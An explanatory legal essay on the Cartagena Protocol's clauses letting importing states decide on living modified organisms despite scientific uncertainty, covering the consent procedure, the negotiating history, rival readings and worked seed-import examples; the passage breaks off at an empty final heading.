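# The lack-of-scientific-certainty clauses of the Cartagena Protocol on Biosafety

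## What the two clauses say and how the Protocol works

The Cartagena Protocol on Biosafety is a treaty on the movement of living modified organisms (LMOs) between countries. An LMO is a living organism with a novel combination of genetic material obtained through modern biotechnology, such as maize that carries a bacterial gene against insects, or salmon with an extra gene for growth hormone. Before anyone ships an LMO abroad for the first time to plant or release it, the country of destination must receive notice. It can then examine the risks and decide whether to let the organism in. Under Articles 10(6) and 11(8), the uncertainty clauses, a lack of scientific certainty about the extent of the danger "shall not prevent" the importing state from taking a decision. Lawyers disagree about how much freedom those words give the state, and much of the disagreement concerns the procedure around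 them.

Governments adopted the Protocol in Montreal on 29 January 2000 as a supplement to the 1992 Convention on Biological Diversity, and it took effect on 11 September 2003. The Convention Secretariat's *Cartagena Protocol on Biosafety Ratification List* (2026) lists 173 Parties as of 6 July 2026, including the European Union, China, India, Japan, Mexico and Brazil. Several large farm exporters are not Parties. The United States, Australia and Russia never signed the Protocol, and Argentina, Canada and Chile signed but never ratified it, according to the Biosafety Clearing-House's *Parties to the Cartagena Protocol and its Supplementary Protocol*. In 2001 the United States, Argentina and Canada had 96 per cent of the world's area under genetically modified (GM) crops, according to *An Explanatory Guide to the Cartagena Protocol on Biosafety* by Mackenzie, Burhenne-Guilmin and colleagues,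 an unofficial commentary written with help from some of the Protocol's negotiators. The Parties still use the Protocol as a forum, and in October 2026 they met in Yerevan at a conference whose decisions included one on the risk assessment of LMOs, according to the Secretariat's *UN Biodiversity Conference charts Yerevan Pathway to accelerate global action for nature* (2026).

The *Cartagena Protocol on Biosafety to the Convention on Biological Diversity* (2000), reproduced by the Centre for International Law, defines "living organism" broadly, as anything biological that can transfer or replicate genetic material, including viruses and sterile plants. It defines "modern biotechnology" more narrowly, as laboratory work on nucleic acids or the fusion of cells from different taxonomic families, which excludes traditional breeding. A kernel of GM maize is therefore an LMO whether it is intended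 for planting or milling, but refined oil from a GM soybean is not, because nothing in it is alive. Most medicines for humans fall outside the Protocol, and the consent procedure does not apply to organisms in transit or to those intended for use inside a closed facility ("contained use").

### Advance informed agreement, step by step

The Protocol calls its procedure of notice, risk assessment and decision "advance informed agreement". The procedure applies before the first intentional shipment of an LMO meant for release into the environment of the destination state (the "Party of import"). Seed for sowing is the standard case.

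The procedure begins with a written notification, which Article 8 requires the exporting state to send, or make the exporter send, to the competent authority of the Party of import. Annex I lists the minimum contents: the exporter and importer, the organism, the inserted gene and how the developer inserted it, the intended use, the quantity, an existing risk assessment, and the organism's legal status in the exporting state, including the reasons for any ban there. The exporting state must also have a law that makes the exporter answerable for the accuracy of this information.

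The Party of import then has ninety days to acknowledge receipt. It must state when the notice arrived, whether the notice appears complete, and whether the Party will follow the procedure of Article 10 or its own domestic rules, which must be consistent with the Protocol. Within the same ninety days it must tell the notifier whether the shipment needs written consent or may go ahead without it after at least ninety more days. Silence counts as permission only if the Party has told the notifier in advance that it will.

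The next step is the risk assessment. Article 10(1) requires decisions to follow Article 15, under which an assessment must be scientifically sound, follow Annex III, and draw at least on the notification and other available scientific evidence. The Party of import must ensure that an assessment is done, but it can require the exporter to carry it out and the notifier to pay for it. These options matter a good deal for a small agriculture ministry with few biologists.

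Annex III describes the risk assessment method. The assessor identifies new characteristics of the organism that could do harm in the environment where it will live, then estimates how likely the harm is and how bad it would be. The assessor uses both estimates to estimate the overall risk and recommends whether that risk is acceptable or manageable. The assessor considers each case separately and compares the organism with its unmodified parent plant or animal in the same environment, for example, GM maize with ordinary maize.

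Two paragraphs of the annex deal with uncertainty directly. Under paragraph 4, assessors should not necessarily take a lack of knowledge or consensus as a sign of "a particular level of risk, an absence of risk, or an acceptable risk". Under paragraph 8(f), they may address uncertainty about the level of risk by asking for more information on the specific point, managing the risk, or monitoring the organism after release. Refusal is not among these options, but they concern what an assessor may do, and the power to refuse is in Article 10(3).

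Under that paragraph the Party of import has 270 days from receipt of the notification to communicate one of four decisions, both to the notifier and to the Biosafety Clearing-House:

- it approves the import, with or without conditions, and explains how the approval applies to later shipments of the same organism;
- it prohibits the import;
- it asks for additional relevant information, in which case the days spent waiting do not count towards the 270;
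- it extends the period by a defined amount of time.

Only approval and prohibition settle whether an import may go ahead. Mackenzie and colleagues point out that a state cannot use the extension to put off a decision indefinitely, because it has to specify the length of the delay. However, the text does not limit that length or how often a state may ask for more data.

A state must give reasons for every decision except unconditional approval (Article 10(4)). A state that refuses because of uncertainty therefore has to write down why, and the notifier can use those reasons in a domestic court or a request for review.

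Under Article 10(5), a Party's failure to communicate its decision within 270 days does not imply consent, and Article 9(4) has the same rule for a missing acknowledgement. Negotiators argued at length over this point. The rule protects governments that lack the staff to respond in time, but it does not excuse them from responding. Mackenzie and colleagues conclude that a Party that stays silent past the deadline is on the face of it in breach of Article 10, even though the exporter still may not ship. They also find that no sentence in the text explicitly forbids a shipment without written consent, and they advise states to put that requirement into national law.

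Under Article 12, the Party of import may review and change a decision at any time in light of new scientific information on possible harm. It must then inform earlier notifiers and the Clearing-House within thirty days and give reasons. The exporting state or the notifier may also ask for a review if circumstances have changed in a way that could alter the risk assessment, or if new scientific or technical information has become available. The Party of import must answer within ninety days and give reasons.

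An exporter who simply thinks that the original refusal was bad science has no ground for requesting a review under Article 12. During the negotiations, delegates discussed a further ground, which would have required reasonable evidence that the decision did not rest on scientific principles and evidence. Mackenzie and colleagues record that the delegates failed to agree on it.

### The separate route for food, feed and processing

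Most GM crops that cross borders are shipped as grain for food, animal feed or milling, and the treaty negotiations nearly failed over whether to put that trade through the same procedure.

By the time the talks collapsed in Cartagena, Colombia, in February 1999, the countries had formed blocs. The Miami Group consisted of Argentina, Australia, Canada, Chile, Uruguay and the United States. Commodities were its main concern because soya, canola and maize made up most of its LMO exports, according to a report from Montreal by SUNS (2000), a news service on trade and development. The group wanted commodities exempted from the consent procedure. It also wanted the Protocol to rank below World Trade Organization (WTO) agreements, according to the Third World Network, an advocacy organisation sympathetic to the other side. The Like-Minded Group, which included China and the developing countries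 outside the Miami Group, wanted strict regulation of all LMOs and a requirement that exporters obtain prior consent for grain as well as seed. Its spokesman, Egziabher, wrote in *Outstanding Issues of the Biosafety Negotiations* that the Miami Group wanted no regulation at all, though he was describing an opponent, and that the European Union often sounded like his own side. In Cartagena, the Union had offered to include commodities in the Protocol but decide how to treat them after it took effect, and the Miami Group rejected the offer. The Compromise Group formed in Cartagena to get the deadlocked blocs talking again, and it supported a separate procedure for commodities. In *The Cartagena Protocol on Biosafety*, the Secretariat of the Convention on Biological Diversity lists its members as Japan, Korea, Mexico, Norway and Switzerland, later joined by Singapore and New Zealand. A Central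 and Eastern European group also took part.

The two camps disagreed about biology as well as trade. Exporters argued that grain bound for mills or feedlots never enters the environment and so cannot threaten biodiversity. Importers replied that grain spills from trucks and that farmers plant grain they buy.

Article 11 sets out the separate procedure. A Party that approves an LMO for domestic use must post the approval on the Biosafety Clearing-House within fifteen days if the organism may later be exported for food, feed or processing. The posting must include the details listed in Annex II, including a risk assessment report. Approvals of field trials are exempt. Exporters do not have to notify anyone in the country of destination, so other states have to check the Clearing-House and decide whether to act.

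An importing state that wants to act may decide under its domestic rules, provided they are consistent with the Protocol's objective (Article 11(4)). Those rules can be as demanding as advance informed agreement, requiring prior notice, assessment and approval. A developing country, or one with an economy in transition, that has no such rules may instead declare through the Clearing-House that it will decide on first imports after a risk assessment under Annex III and within a predictable period of at most 270 days. If it then fails to decide, Article 11(7) provides that its silence does not imply consent "or refusal". Article 10(5) does not mention refusal, and Mackenzie and colleagues think the negotiators added the words on purpose, though they call the practical effect unclear. An exporter of grain can at least argue that the lack of a decision does not bar the shipment.

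The posting duty in Article 11(1) binds only Parties, so it does not apply to the United States, Argentina or Canada, which export grain but are not Parties.

### Article 10(6), phrase by phrase

The clause is one long sentence, and its official wording is in the Convention on Biological Diversity's *Article 10. Decision Procedure*. Its parts set out, in order, when the clause applies, what it permits and what the permission is for.

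Article 10(6) begins "Lack of scientific certainty due to insufficient relevant scientific information and knowledge", so the uncertainty must come from a gap in knowledge. Mackenzie and colleagues say the gap may concern the organism, the environment that will receive it, or the interaction of the two. The wording fits less well when experts have ample data but disagree. Annex III mentions a lack of "scientific consensus" as well as a lack of knowledge, but Article 10(6) does not mention consensus. A government faced with divided experts would also have to argue that their disagreement is a sign of insufficient knowledge, which is plausible in many cases.

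The uncertainty concerns "the extent of the potential adverse effects" of the organism. "Extent" has two possible readings. On a strict reading, the state must already have identified a possible harm, and only its size is in doubt. On a looser reading, the extent can be zero, so doubt about whether any harm exists also counts. "Potential" supports the looser reading, since nobody has to show that harm has occurred or is probable. The harm also does not have to be serious.

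The effects must be on biological diversity "in the Party of import", so a state cannot rely on the clause to protect a neighbour's forests. The clause then adds "taking also into account risks to human health", a phrase that appears throughout the treaty because delegates could not agree on whether the treaty should cover health. Some read the phrase as covering only health risks that arise from damage to biodiversity, while others include direct risks, such as allergenic pollen or unsafe food. Mackenzie and colleagues think it can be read either way, and that each Party has some latitude until the Parties decide together.

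On its wording, Article 10(6) also covers only trade between Parties, because Article 3 defines "import" as movement into one Party from another Party. For shipments from a non-Party such as the United States, Article 24 requires consistency with the Protocol's objective and leaves the details to national law or separate agreements. An importing state has a fair argument for treating both kinds of shipment alike, but that argument rests on the objective's reference to the precautionary approach rather than on the text of Article 10(6).

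Under the clause, a lack of scientific certainty "shall not prevent that Party from taking a decision". This allows a government to act but does not require it to. One government may approve an LMO despite the same uncertainty that its neighbour relies on to refuse it, and both act within the clause. The clause does not use the word "refuse", but it covers a ban because it applies to a decision "as referred to in paragraph 3", and a ban is one of the four decisions listed there.

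The Protocol does not define "as appropriate", which appears between commas after "decision". The phrase may simply let the importing state choose among the four decisions. It may also require the decision to suit the risk and the state of the evidence, which would give an exporter grounds to contest a decision that did not.

The clause ends with its purpose, "in order to avoid or minimize such potential adverse effects", where "such" refers to harm to biodiversity and health. A ban meant to shield local maize growers from cheaper seed would fall outside the clause, whatever the state of the science. Article 26 separately allows a state to consider socio-economic concerns that arise from an LMO's impact on biodiversity, provided it does so consistently with its other international obligations.

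The inclusion of this sentence in the body of the treaty was a victory for supporters of a precautionary clause. Opponents had wanted to confine precaution to the preamble and the statement of objectives. They argued that the whole Protocol was already precautionary, since no one had proved any specific damage from LMOs, and they feared that governments would use an operative clause as cover for protectionism. Supporters answered that experience with the organisms was short, especially in developing countries, and that uncertainty can remain even after a proper risk assessment. The dispute continued until the end of the negotiations. Shortly before the final session, the Like-Minded Group asked to drop the precautionary principle from the list of matters for discussion, and the Miami Group insisted on keeping it there, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 24–28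 January 2000* (2000).

Mackenzie and colleagues report that once delegates had the wording of Article 10(6), they put it into Article 11(8) without further debate. The delegates changed the description of the organism to one "intended for direct use as food or feed, or for processing", and dropped the reference to paragraph 3 because Article 11 has no list of four decisions.

The two clauses differ more in the rules that surround them. A decision under Article 10 must accord with Article 15 and must include reasons unless it is an unconditional approval. Article 11 has no equivalent of either rule. Article 15(2) requires the Party of import to ensure a risk assessment for decisions "taken under Article 10" but does not mention Article 11, under which an Annex III assessment is compulsory only for a state that has made the developing-country declaration. An exporter's right to request a review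 under Article 12(2) also applies only to Article 10 decisions. The same uncertainty wording is therefore subject to fewer procedural checks in the grain trade, where the exporting countries had most to lose. Those countries had kept grain out of advance informed agreement, but under the looser procedure that applies instead, importing states also have fewer obligations to them.

### The clauses beside Rio Principle 15

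The preamble of the Protocol reaffirms the precautionary approach, and Article 1 makes it part of the objective. Both refer to Principle 15 of the United Nations Conference on Environment and Development's *Rio Declaration on Environment and Development* (1992). Principle 15 is non-binding, and it is the text usually cited for the idea that uncertainty is no reason to postpone protection against serious harm. The uncertainty clauses derive from Principle 15, but their wording differs from it in nearly every respect.

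| | Rio Principle 15 | Article 10(6) | Article 11(8) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal force | Non-binding | Binding on Parties | Binding on Parties |
| Harm | "Serious or irreversible damage" | "Potential adverse effects", with no threshold | As in 10(6) |
| Uncertainty | Lack of "full scientific certainty" | Lack of scientific certainty, caused by insufficient information and knowledge | As in 10(6) |
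| Effect | No reason for postponing measures | No bar to a decision on import | As in 10(6) |
| Limit on the measure | "Cost-effective" | "As appropriate", from the four decisions in 10(3) | "As appropriate", with no list |

Principle 15 bars governments from using scientific uncertainty as an excuse for inaction, but only where the threatened damage is serious and the remedy is cost-effective. Article 10(6) addresses an exporter's objection that a government should not act without scientific certainty, and it has neither of those conditions. Mackenzie and colleagues count Article 10(6) among the most explicit applications of precaution in any multilateral environmental agreement.

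In other respects the clause is narrower than Principle 15. It covers only decisions on imports and only harm in the importing country. It also specifies a cause of the uncertainty, which Principle 15 does not. Because Article 1 sets the Protocol's objective "in accordance with" the precautionary approach of Principle 15, an exporting state could argue that the missing threshold should be read back in, since precaution in the Protocol was never meant for trivial harm. But the drafters knew the Rio wording, cited it twice, and used different wording in the operative text.

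### One maize seed, from notice to review

Suppose a seed company in one Party has developed an insect-resistant maize and wants to sell it to farmers in another Party, where villagers still grow old local varieties and a wild relative of maize grows along the field edges.

On day 0, the authority in the importing country receives the complete notification, including a risk assessment based on trials in the exporting country. On day 60, within the ninety days allowed, the authority acknowledges receipt and states that it will follow Article 10 and that no seed may enter without its written consent.

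Its assessors quickly identify the likely problem, which is that pollen could carry the new gene into the local varieties and the wild plants. They cannot tell how often that would happen or whether the gene would then spread, because the company ran its trials in a cooler climate with no wild relatives nearby. On day 120 the authority asks for data on cross-pollination under local conditions. The company takes sixty days to reply, and those days do not count toward the authority's 270-day limit, so the deadline moves to day 330.

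The reply consists of a computer model and some figures from a third country. The assessors complete the Annex III steps as far as they can. They have identified a hazard and have a rough range for its likelihood, but almost no information on its consequences. Under paragraph 8(f), they consider whether buffer strips and monitoring would be enough, and conclude that nobody could recall the gene once it had spread.

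On day 310 the authority prohibits the import under Article 10(3)(b), relying on Article 10(6). In written reasons sent to the company and the Biosafety Clearing-House, it addresses each element of the clause by explaining what is unknown (the fate of the gene in local and wild maize), why it is unknown (no trials in comparable conditions), and what the ban is meant to avoid. If the authority had let day 330 pass without communicating a decision, the seed would still have had no consent, but the country would have breached its duty to decide.

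The company now pays for two seasons of trials in a climate like that of the importing country, with wild relatives in the plots. On day 1,100 it submits the results and requests a review under Article 12(2), on the ground that additional scientific information has become available. The authority must respond, with reasons, by day 1,190. This time the text gives it no express right to pause the deadline while it asks for more data, to extend the period, or to charge the company for the work. Mackenzie and colleagues expect these gaps to cause problems for countries with small budgets. The authority may approve the seed, with or without conditions such as a minimum distance from local varieties, or maintain the ban. To maintain the ban because of uncertainty, it would have to explain what is still unknown after the new trials.

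## The view that the clauses give importing states a right to refuse

In the maize example, the authority banned the seed because it could not tell what the inserted gene would do in local fields. Many of the Protocol's negotiators, and many lawyers who have since written about it, think the uncertainty clauses entitle a state to do this. Mackenzie and colleagues write that when the conditions of either clause hold, the Party of import "has the right under the Protocol to take precautionary measures". According to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin, the European Union argued at the Montreal talks in January 2000 that governments should have a "sovereign right to take decisions to avert irreversible damage". Lim Li Lin of the Third World Network wrote after the talks that importing countries would be able to regulate genetically engineered food on the basis of the precautionary principle. In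 the industry press, BioCentury's *Biosafety treaty deal* (2000) described the Protocol as validating the use of precaution "to ban imports of LMOs".

### The argument from the text

Böckenförde observes in *The Operationalization of the Precautionary Approach in International Environmental Law Treaties* that treaty drafters often put precaution in a preamble or a statement of objectives, in terms that bind nobody. The preamble of the Convention on Biological Diversity, for example, uses "should not" where the uncertainty clauses use "shall not". The clauses are also among the operative rules on import decisions. At Montreal the Miami Group of exporters wanted to delete the precaution paragraph, and argued that the references in the preamble, the objective and the risk assessment annex were enough. The Like-Minded Group of developing countries replied that a reference in the preamble alone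 would be unacceptable. Both sides evidently expected the paragraph to have an effect that the other references did not.

The Secretariat of the Convention on Biological Diversity, in its history of the negotiations, records that the Miami Group also objected that the paragraph was superfluous and that its wording differed from Principle 15. These objections are hard to reconcile, because a paragraph that departs from Principle 15 does not merely repeat it.

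The uncertainty clauses have no threshold of serious harm and no test of cost-effectiveness. Other environmental treaties kept some version of the Rio Declaration's threshold. The 1992 climate convention repeats the phrase "serious or irreversible damage", and the preamble of the Convention on Biological Diversity refers to a threat of "significant reduction or loss of biological diversity".

Böckenförde compares the result with the Delaney Clause, a US law of the 1950s that bans any food additive found to cause cancer, however small the risk. In his view, Article 10(6) would let a government pass a similar law against LMOs that harm biodiversity. One of his examples is the monarch butterfly. In a laboratory study, fewer monarch caterpillars survived on leaves dusted with pollen from insect-resistant maize than on leaves dusted with ordinary maize pollen. The US Department of Agriculture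 then commissioned studies, most of which suggested that the threat was quite limited. Böckenförde thinks the published data would still be enough to invoke the clause, even though scientists disputed them and doubted that the risk mattered for biodiversity.

The clauses also set no date on which a refusal lapses, whereas the WTO's SPS Agreement treats measures based on insufficient evidence as provisional. At Montreal, one negotiating group proposed a text in two parts, the first on precaution and the second on a duty to review the importing state's action once more scientific information became available. The groups agreed to delete the second part.

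During the negotiations, Australia proposed a right to request a review of decisions that lacked a scientific basis, but delegates did not agree on it. In 1998 they added to the proposal bracketed references to socio-economic, cultural and precautionary grounds, and in 1999 the chair of the working group left the provision out of his draft. An exporter with new information can still request a review under Article 12, but if the information leaves the main question open, the Protocol does not oblige the importing state to lift its ban.

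### The argument from limited capacity

Developing countries also wanted the right because many of them had few people who could assess an LMO, and because their experience with hazardous waste and chemicals had made them wary of new imports. Mackenzie, in *The International Regulation of Modern Biotechnology*, describes the concern that they might become "testing" or "dumping" grounds for harmful technologies. She argues that they need "secure policy space" to decide whether and how to adopt GM crops.

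Supporters of the right to refuse see the uncertainty clauses as protecting a ministry that responds but has too little information to be confident that an organism is safe, much as the Protocol protects a government that does not respond at all. In the 1997 talks, the United States wanted a government that did not respond within a fixed period to count as having consented. Many developing countries opposed both the deadline and the implied consent because they doubted that they could respond in time. The dispute arose again over grain in December 1999, when Juan Mayr, the Colombian environment minister who presided over the final talks, circulated a paper under which grain shipments could go ahead to any Party that had not reacted within 270 days. The Like-Minded Group objected to the implied consent, and the final text does not treat silence as consent for either seed or grain.

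The Protocol has other remedies for a shortage of staff, which weakens the argument somewhat. An importing state can make the exporter carry out the risk assessment, and governments set up a roster of experts to help with difficult decisions. The clauses also refer to "insufficient relevant scientific information and knowledge", which most naturally means gaps in what science has established, not a ministry's lack of experts. A state that refused maize only because nobody on its staff could follow an adequate dossier would have a weak case.

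Supporters can answer that a shortage of experts and a shortage of knowledge often go together. Risk depends on the receiving environment, as Mackenzie notes, and a country with few ecologists is likely to have fields and wild plants that nobody has studied. This argument is good for seed that will grow beside wild relatives but weaker for grain that will be milled.

Mackenzie reads the clauses as allowing precautionary action under uncertainty, but she does not treat the matter as settled. She wants courts, governments or new agreements to recognise a wider range of justifications for trade measures, which suggests that the existing texts did not yet give poor importers the security she had in mind. She also points out that developing countries tend to take a different position at the WTO, where they worry about barriers to their own exports. The countries that buy those exports could also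 use a broad right to refuse.

### From "prohibiting the import" to "taking a decision"

In 1997 South Africa and Norway proposed early versions of a rule allowing a state to prohibit an import if the information supplied was insufficient. Negotiators added a reference to the precautionary principle in February 1998. By February 1999, when the talks failed in Cartagena, draft Article 8(7) provided that a lack of "full scientific certainty or of scientific consensus" about potential adverse effects would not prevent the Party of import from "prohibiting the import".

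On paper this was the strongest version of the right to refuse, but it had less support than some later accounts suggest. The Convention on Biological Diversity's official report of the Cartagena session includes an EU package that deleted Article 8(7), though it kept the reference to precaution in Article 1. The Miami Group's package also deleted Article 8(7), and would have changed "in accordance with" the precautionary approach in Article 1 to "noting" it. In January 2000, however, a press report, edie's *International GM trade hinges on right to refuse imports*, described EU negotiators as having long insisted that precaution was essential to the Protocol.

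The Like-Minded Group had offered to give up a precautionary approach in risk assessment, among other things, in return for consent rules that covered grain. But it did not offer to give up precaution altogether. According to GRAIN, a campaign group, developing countries would not yield on certain points, including precaution as a "fundamental tenet".

By the Montreal session the EU had changed its position. The Earth Negotiations Bulletin lists it among the supporters of the existing paragraph, while according to the Secretariat's history it asked for "appropriate wording". On either account, only the Miami Group still wanted the paragraph deleted. In December 2003 the EU's Council called precaution "one of the foundations of the Protocol", in conclusions reproduced by biodiv.be (2020).

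The contact group on trade issues could not agree on a text, so its chair drafted two options. Under the first, importing states might have to take decisions even without scientific certainty, while under the second, a lack of certainty "shall not prevent" them from doing so. The Bulletin reports that the first option prevailed, but the adopted wording follows the second. Delegates settled the wording in informal talks on 28 January, the day before they adopted the Protocol.

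| | February 1999 draft | January 2000 text | Effect on a right to refuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the state may do | "Prohibiting the import" | "Taking a decision, as appropriate" | Less explicit about bans, but also covers conditions |
| Kind of uncertainty | Lack of full certainty or of consensus | Lack of certainty due to insufficient information and knowledge | Harder to rely on disagreement among experts |
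| What is uncertain | The potential adverse effects | The "extent" of the potential adverse effects | Arguably narrower |
| Grain for food, feed or processing | No equivalent clause | Article 11(8) | Much wider |

The compromise gave importing states a somewhat less clear text that covers much more trade. The 1999 paragraph was part of the consent procedure, and the chair's draft excluded grain from that procedure. The final text applies the same uncertainty wording to the grain trade. Importers also secured a binding paragraph that two of the main negotiating groups had been ready to delete a year earlier.

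### Whether a right to decide is a right to refuse

An exporting state can use the change of verb to argue against this view. Delegates replaced "prohibiting the import" with "taking a decision". On a strict reading, the clause then protects only the power to decide, which the importing state already has under Article 10(3), and leaves open whether a particular refusal is lawful.

Supporters have a good answer, because the decisions in paragraph 3 include a ban and the state must take its decision "in order to avoid or minimize" harm. Unconditional approval does neither, so the clause must chiefly concern bans and conditions. Mackenzie and colleagues add that the basic question in the negotiations was whether a state still uncertain after a risk assessment should be able to prohibit the import or attach conditions to it. The more neutral verb extended the clause to conditions while still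 covering bans.

The right is limited, because "shall not prevent" rules out only the objection that the science is incomplete. An exporter can still object that the state is really protecting its own farmers, or that it ignored the duty to base its decision on a risk assessment, the duty on which the rival reading is based. At Montreal, the EU took a narrower position than the adopted text. It referred to "irreversible damage" and accepted that decisions should rest on science-based risk assessment and should not be arbitrary.

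Böckenförde cites an argument by Bernasconi-Osterwalder that the right to act becomes a duty once the damage is serious or irreversible enough to meet the test in Principle 15. He rejects this argument because Principle 15 only rules out scientific uncertainty as an excuse for delay, and a government may have other reasons for doing nothing.

The phrase "as appropriate" could bring back some of the cost-effectiveness requirement that the drafters left out. Böckenförde suggests reading it in the light of Article 1, which refers to Principle 15 and its call for cost-effective measures. A total ban would then be hard to defend if a strip of bare land around the crop would be enough. Supporters of a right to refuse can reply that this reading indirectly restores a test that the drafters knew and omitted. Under Principle 15, states are also to apply precaution "according to their capabilities",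 so a poor country could argue that a ban it can enforce at the port is more appropriate than planting conditions it has no inspectors to check. "As appropriate" probably excludes a ban wildly out of proportion to the feared harm, but it is too vague to support a strict cost test.

The duty to give reasons limits the right to refuse in a more practical way. A state that refuses seed has to explain its decision, and citing uncertainty alone would explain very little. Once the state has said what it does not know, the exporter can find out, as the seed company did in the maize example. But Article 10(4) sets no standard for how good the reasons must be, and delegates dropped the Australian proposal that would have let exporters challenge the scientific basis for a refusal. Article 11, which covers grain, includes no duty to give reasons.

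The word "extent" is harder for supporters of this view to explain. Böckenförde defends the strict reading, on which a state must first have evidence that the effect exists. The drafting history supports this reading. The EU's original proposal at Montreal also covered uncertainty about the "existence" and "nature" of adverse effects, and delegates dropped those words after the Miami Group objected. On Böckenförde's reading, a state that has identified no potential harm because the science is missing cannot use Article 10(6) to refuse an import, and may only extend its deadline. Mackenzie and colleagues, however, think the clause also applies when there is too little information to carry out a risk assessment.

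Böckenförde has the stronger argument here, since the drafters considered the broader wording and left it out. The difference may be small in practice. A single disputed study can satisfy his test, as the monarch example shows, and a state without such evidence can extend the deadline by a defined period while the exporter waits for consent. Böckenförde considers the clause a weak statement of precaution, yet expects it may become "a very effective tool to regulate trade in LMOs".

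## The view that the clauses leave decisions bound to risk assessment

On the narrower reading, the words "shall not prevent" mean only that a government may act before scientists have settled the question. The rest of the procedure still applies, so the government must first assess the organism and connect its decision to what the assessors found or could not find out.

This reading suits the exporting countries. *Risk Assessment and Precaution in the Biosafety Protocol* (Hill, Johnston and Sendashonga, 2004) reports that the Miami Group doubted whether precaution would lead to decisions based on sound science. The article argues that risk assessment and precaution are compatible because they serve different functions. Hill and Sendashonga worked on biosafety at the Convention's Secretariat, but the article was written in a personal capacity.

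### The argument from Articles 10(1) and 15

Article 10(1) requires the Party of import's decisions to be "in accordance with Article 15", the article on risk assessment. It makes no exception for decisions taken under uncertainty, and neither does Article 10(6). The drafters made exceptions explicit elsewhere, beginning the exemptions in Articles 5 and 6, on medicines, transit and contained use, with "Notwithstanding Article 4". Article 10(6) has no such opening, so the natural conclusion is that it and Article 10(1) govern the same decision.

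The review procedure presupposes that the state has met its duty under Article 15(2) to ensure that a risk assessment is carried out. One ground for review is a change in circumstances that may affect "the risk assessment upon which the decision was based". If a state could ban seed without an assessment, an exporter could not invoke that ground. A state cannot avoid the duty by using its domestic procedure instead of Article 10, because that procedure must be consistent with the Protocol. Mackenzie and colleagues expect a consistent procedure to include a scientifically sound assessment.

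Critics of the exporters also accept the duty to assess risk. Lim Li Ching (2025), writing for the Third World Network about a dispute over new guidance, calls risk assessment "a central obligation of Parties" in *Discussions on risk assessment of living modified organisms stuck in a loop*.

The Protocol is less clear about how closely the decision must follow the assessment. Mackenzie and colleagues write that the decision must be "based on" a risk assessment, which suggests that the findings must support the decision. But the treaty's phrase is "in accordance with Article 15", and Article 15 mainly concerns how to carry out an assessment and who pays for it. Under Annex III, the assessors only make a "recommendation" on whether the risks are acceptable or manageable. A minister could read a competent assessment, disagree with its recommendation and arguably still comply with Article 10(1).

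An exporter who wants to tie decisions more closely to risk assessment can cite Article 16(2), which requires states to impose measures based on risk assessment "to the extent necessary to prevent adverse effects". The exporter can read "necessary" as an upper limit on those measures. Mackenzie and colleagues instead read the paragraph as a duty to protect. They think it is stronger than the uncertainty clauses because it requires states to prevent harm, while those clauses refer only to avoiding or minimising it. The wording allows both readings, which weakens the exporter's argument.

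The argument is much weaker for grain, because Article 15(2) does not cover decisions under Article 11. Mackenzie and colleagues observe that countries with approval systems for GM food and feed generally require a risk assessment, but national law imposes that requirement. They also note that Annex III is mainly a guide to environmental risk. A state that chose to follow it for grain would need other guidance on food safety.

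### How uncertainty enters an assessment

Hill and colleagues describe risk assessment as a way of evaluating risks, and precaution as an attitude of decision makers. Assessors should report what they do not know as fully as they can. Decision makers then choose how much risk to accept, on their own behalf or the public's. Two governments can therefore read the same assessment and reach different decisions without either misusing the science.

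This division of labour explains the rule in Annex III that missing knowledge does not necessarily indicate either danger or safety. Researchers usually start by assuming that two things are unrelated, and drop the assumption only when the evidence is convincing. A small trial in variable weather can easily miss a real effect, which is called a false negative, so an assessor should not take "no effect found" to mean "no risk". The rule also guards against false positives, or reports of effects that do not exist, which may keep useful crops off the market.

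Gaps can appear at each of the four main steps of an Annex III assessment, which cover hazard, likelihood, consequence and overall risk.

The monarch butterfly case shows why exporters want governments to complete all four steps of a risk assessment. Böckenförde thinks the disputed data are enough to invoke Article 10(6), but the laboratory study established only a hazard. According to Hill and colleagues, a later risk assessment found that monarchs in the field were exposed to much lower doses, so the risk was probably not significant. On the narrower reading, a government would have to consider how much pollen the caterpillars eat before invoking the article.

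The Protocol has no formula for the last step. Mackenzie and colleagues point out that people may find an unlikely disaster less acceptable than a likely nuisance, even if the overall risk is about the same. Assessors may express the result in words or numbers, and should highlight gaps in knowledge.

### One unknown and three possible decisions

Suppose a company wants to export insect-resistant sunflower seed to a country where wild sunflowers grow along roads and field edges. The assessors reach the following position:

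| Step | What the assessors know | What they do not know |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard | Wild plants that acquire the gene could gain an advantage | Nothing important |
| Likelihood | The crop and the wild plants flower together and can cross | The exact rate of crossing |
| Consequence | The gene can protect wild sunflowers from insects and help them produce more seed | Whether more seed would mean more wild plants, at the expense of other species |
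| Overall risk | The gene will probably spread | Whether its spread would do harm |

The entry on seed production reflects an experiment on wild sunflowers that Hill and colleagues cite. The exact rate of crossing matters little, because even rare crosses would let the gene become established if it helps the plants. The decision therefore depends on one unknown, whether extra seed would increase the wild population.

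The authority can ask the company for data on whether a shortage of seed limits the wild sunflower population. Without releasing the modified crop, researchers could scatter extra seed from ordinary wild sunflowers on local plots and count the plants over several seasons. If the number of plants hardly changed, a shortage of seed would not be what limits the population, and the main worry would shrink. Annex III supports this kind of request, since it refers to further information "on the specific issues of concern". Article 16(4) also requires states to try to ensure a suitable period of observation before an organism goes into use. Mackenzie and colleagues warn that for short-lived plants this may mean observing for many life cycles.

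The authority could approve planting with conditions, such as allowing it only in districts with no wild sunflowers and requiring farmers to remove stray plants in later years. Other common measures are empty strips around the fields and border rows of unmodified plants to catch pollen. These would be weak protection where wild sunflowers grow nearby. Hill and colleagues cite a US National Research Council review, which concluded that gene flow between compatible species growing together "cannot practically be controlled". Monitoring would show that the gene had escaped, but nobody could then recall it. Mackenzie and colleagues add that such measures come mostly from countries with large, centrally managed farms and may need changes to work among many smallholdings.

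If wild sunflowers grow in every farming district and the company will not pay for the plots, the authority can prohibit the import. In its reasons, it would explain how harm could occur, the evidence that the gene helps wild plants, what information about their numbers is missing, and why the available conditions are inadequate. The company could object that nobody has shown that the wild population would grow. Even on the narrower reading of Article 10(6), that lack of proof does not prevent the authority from refusing the import.

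A gene for herbicide tolerance could reach the wild plants just as easily, but Hill and colleagues see no reason to expect it to help wild plants that nobody sprays. The same doubt about the rate of crossing would then be a poor reason for a ban, unless road crews or farmers used that herbicide on the wild plants. A government that refused both sunflowers simply because "gene flow is uncertain" would miss this difference, which the assessment reveals.

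### The protectionism objection

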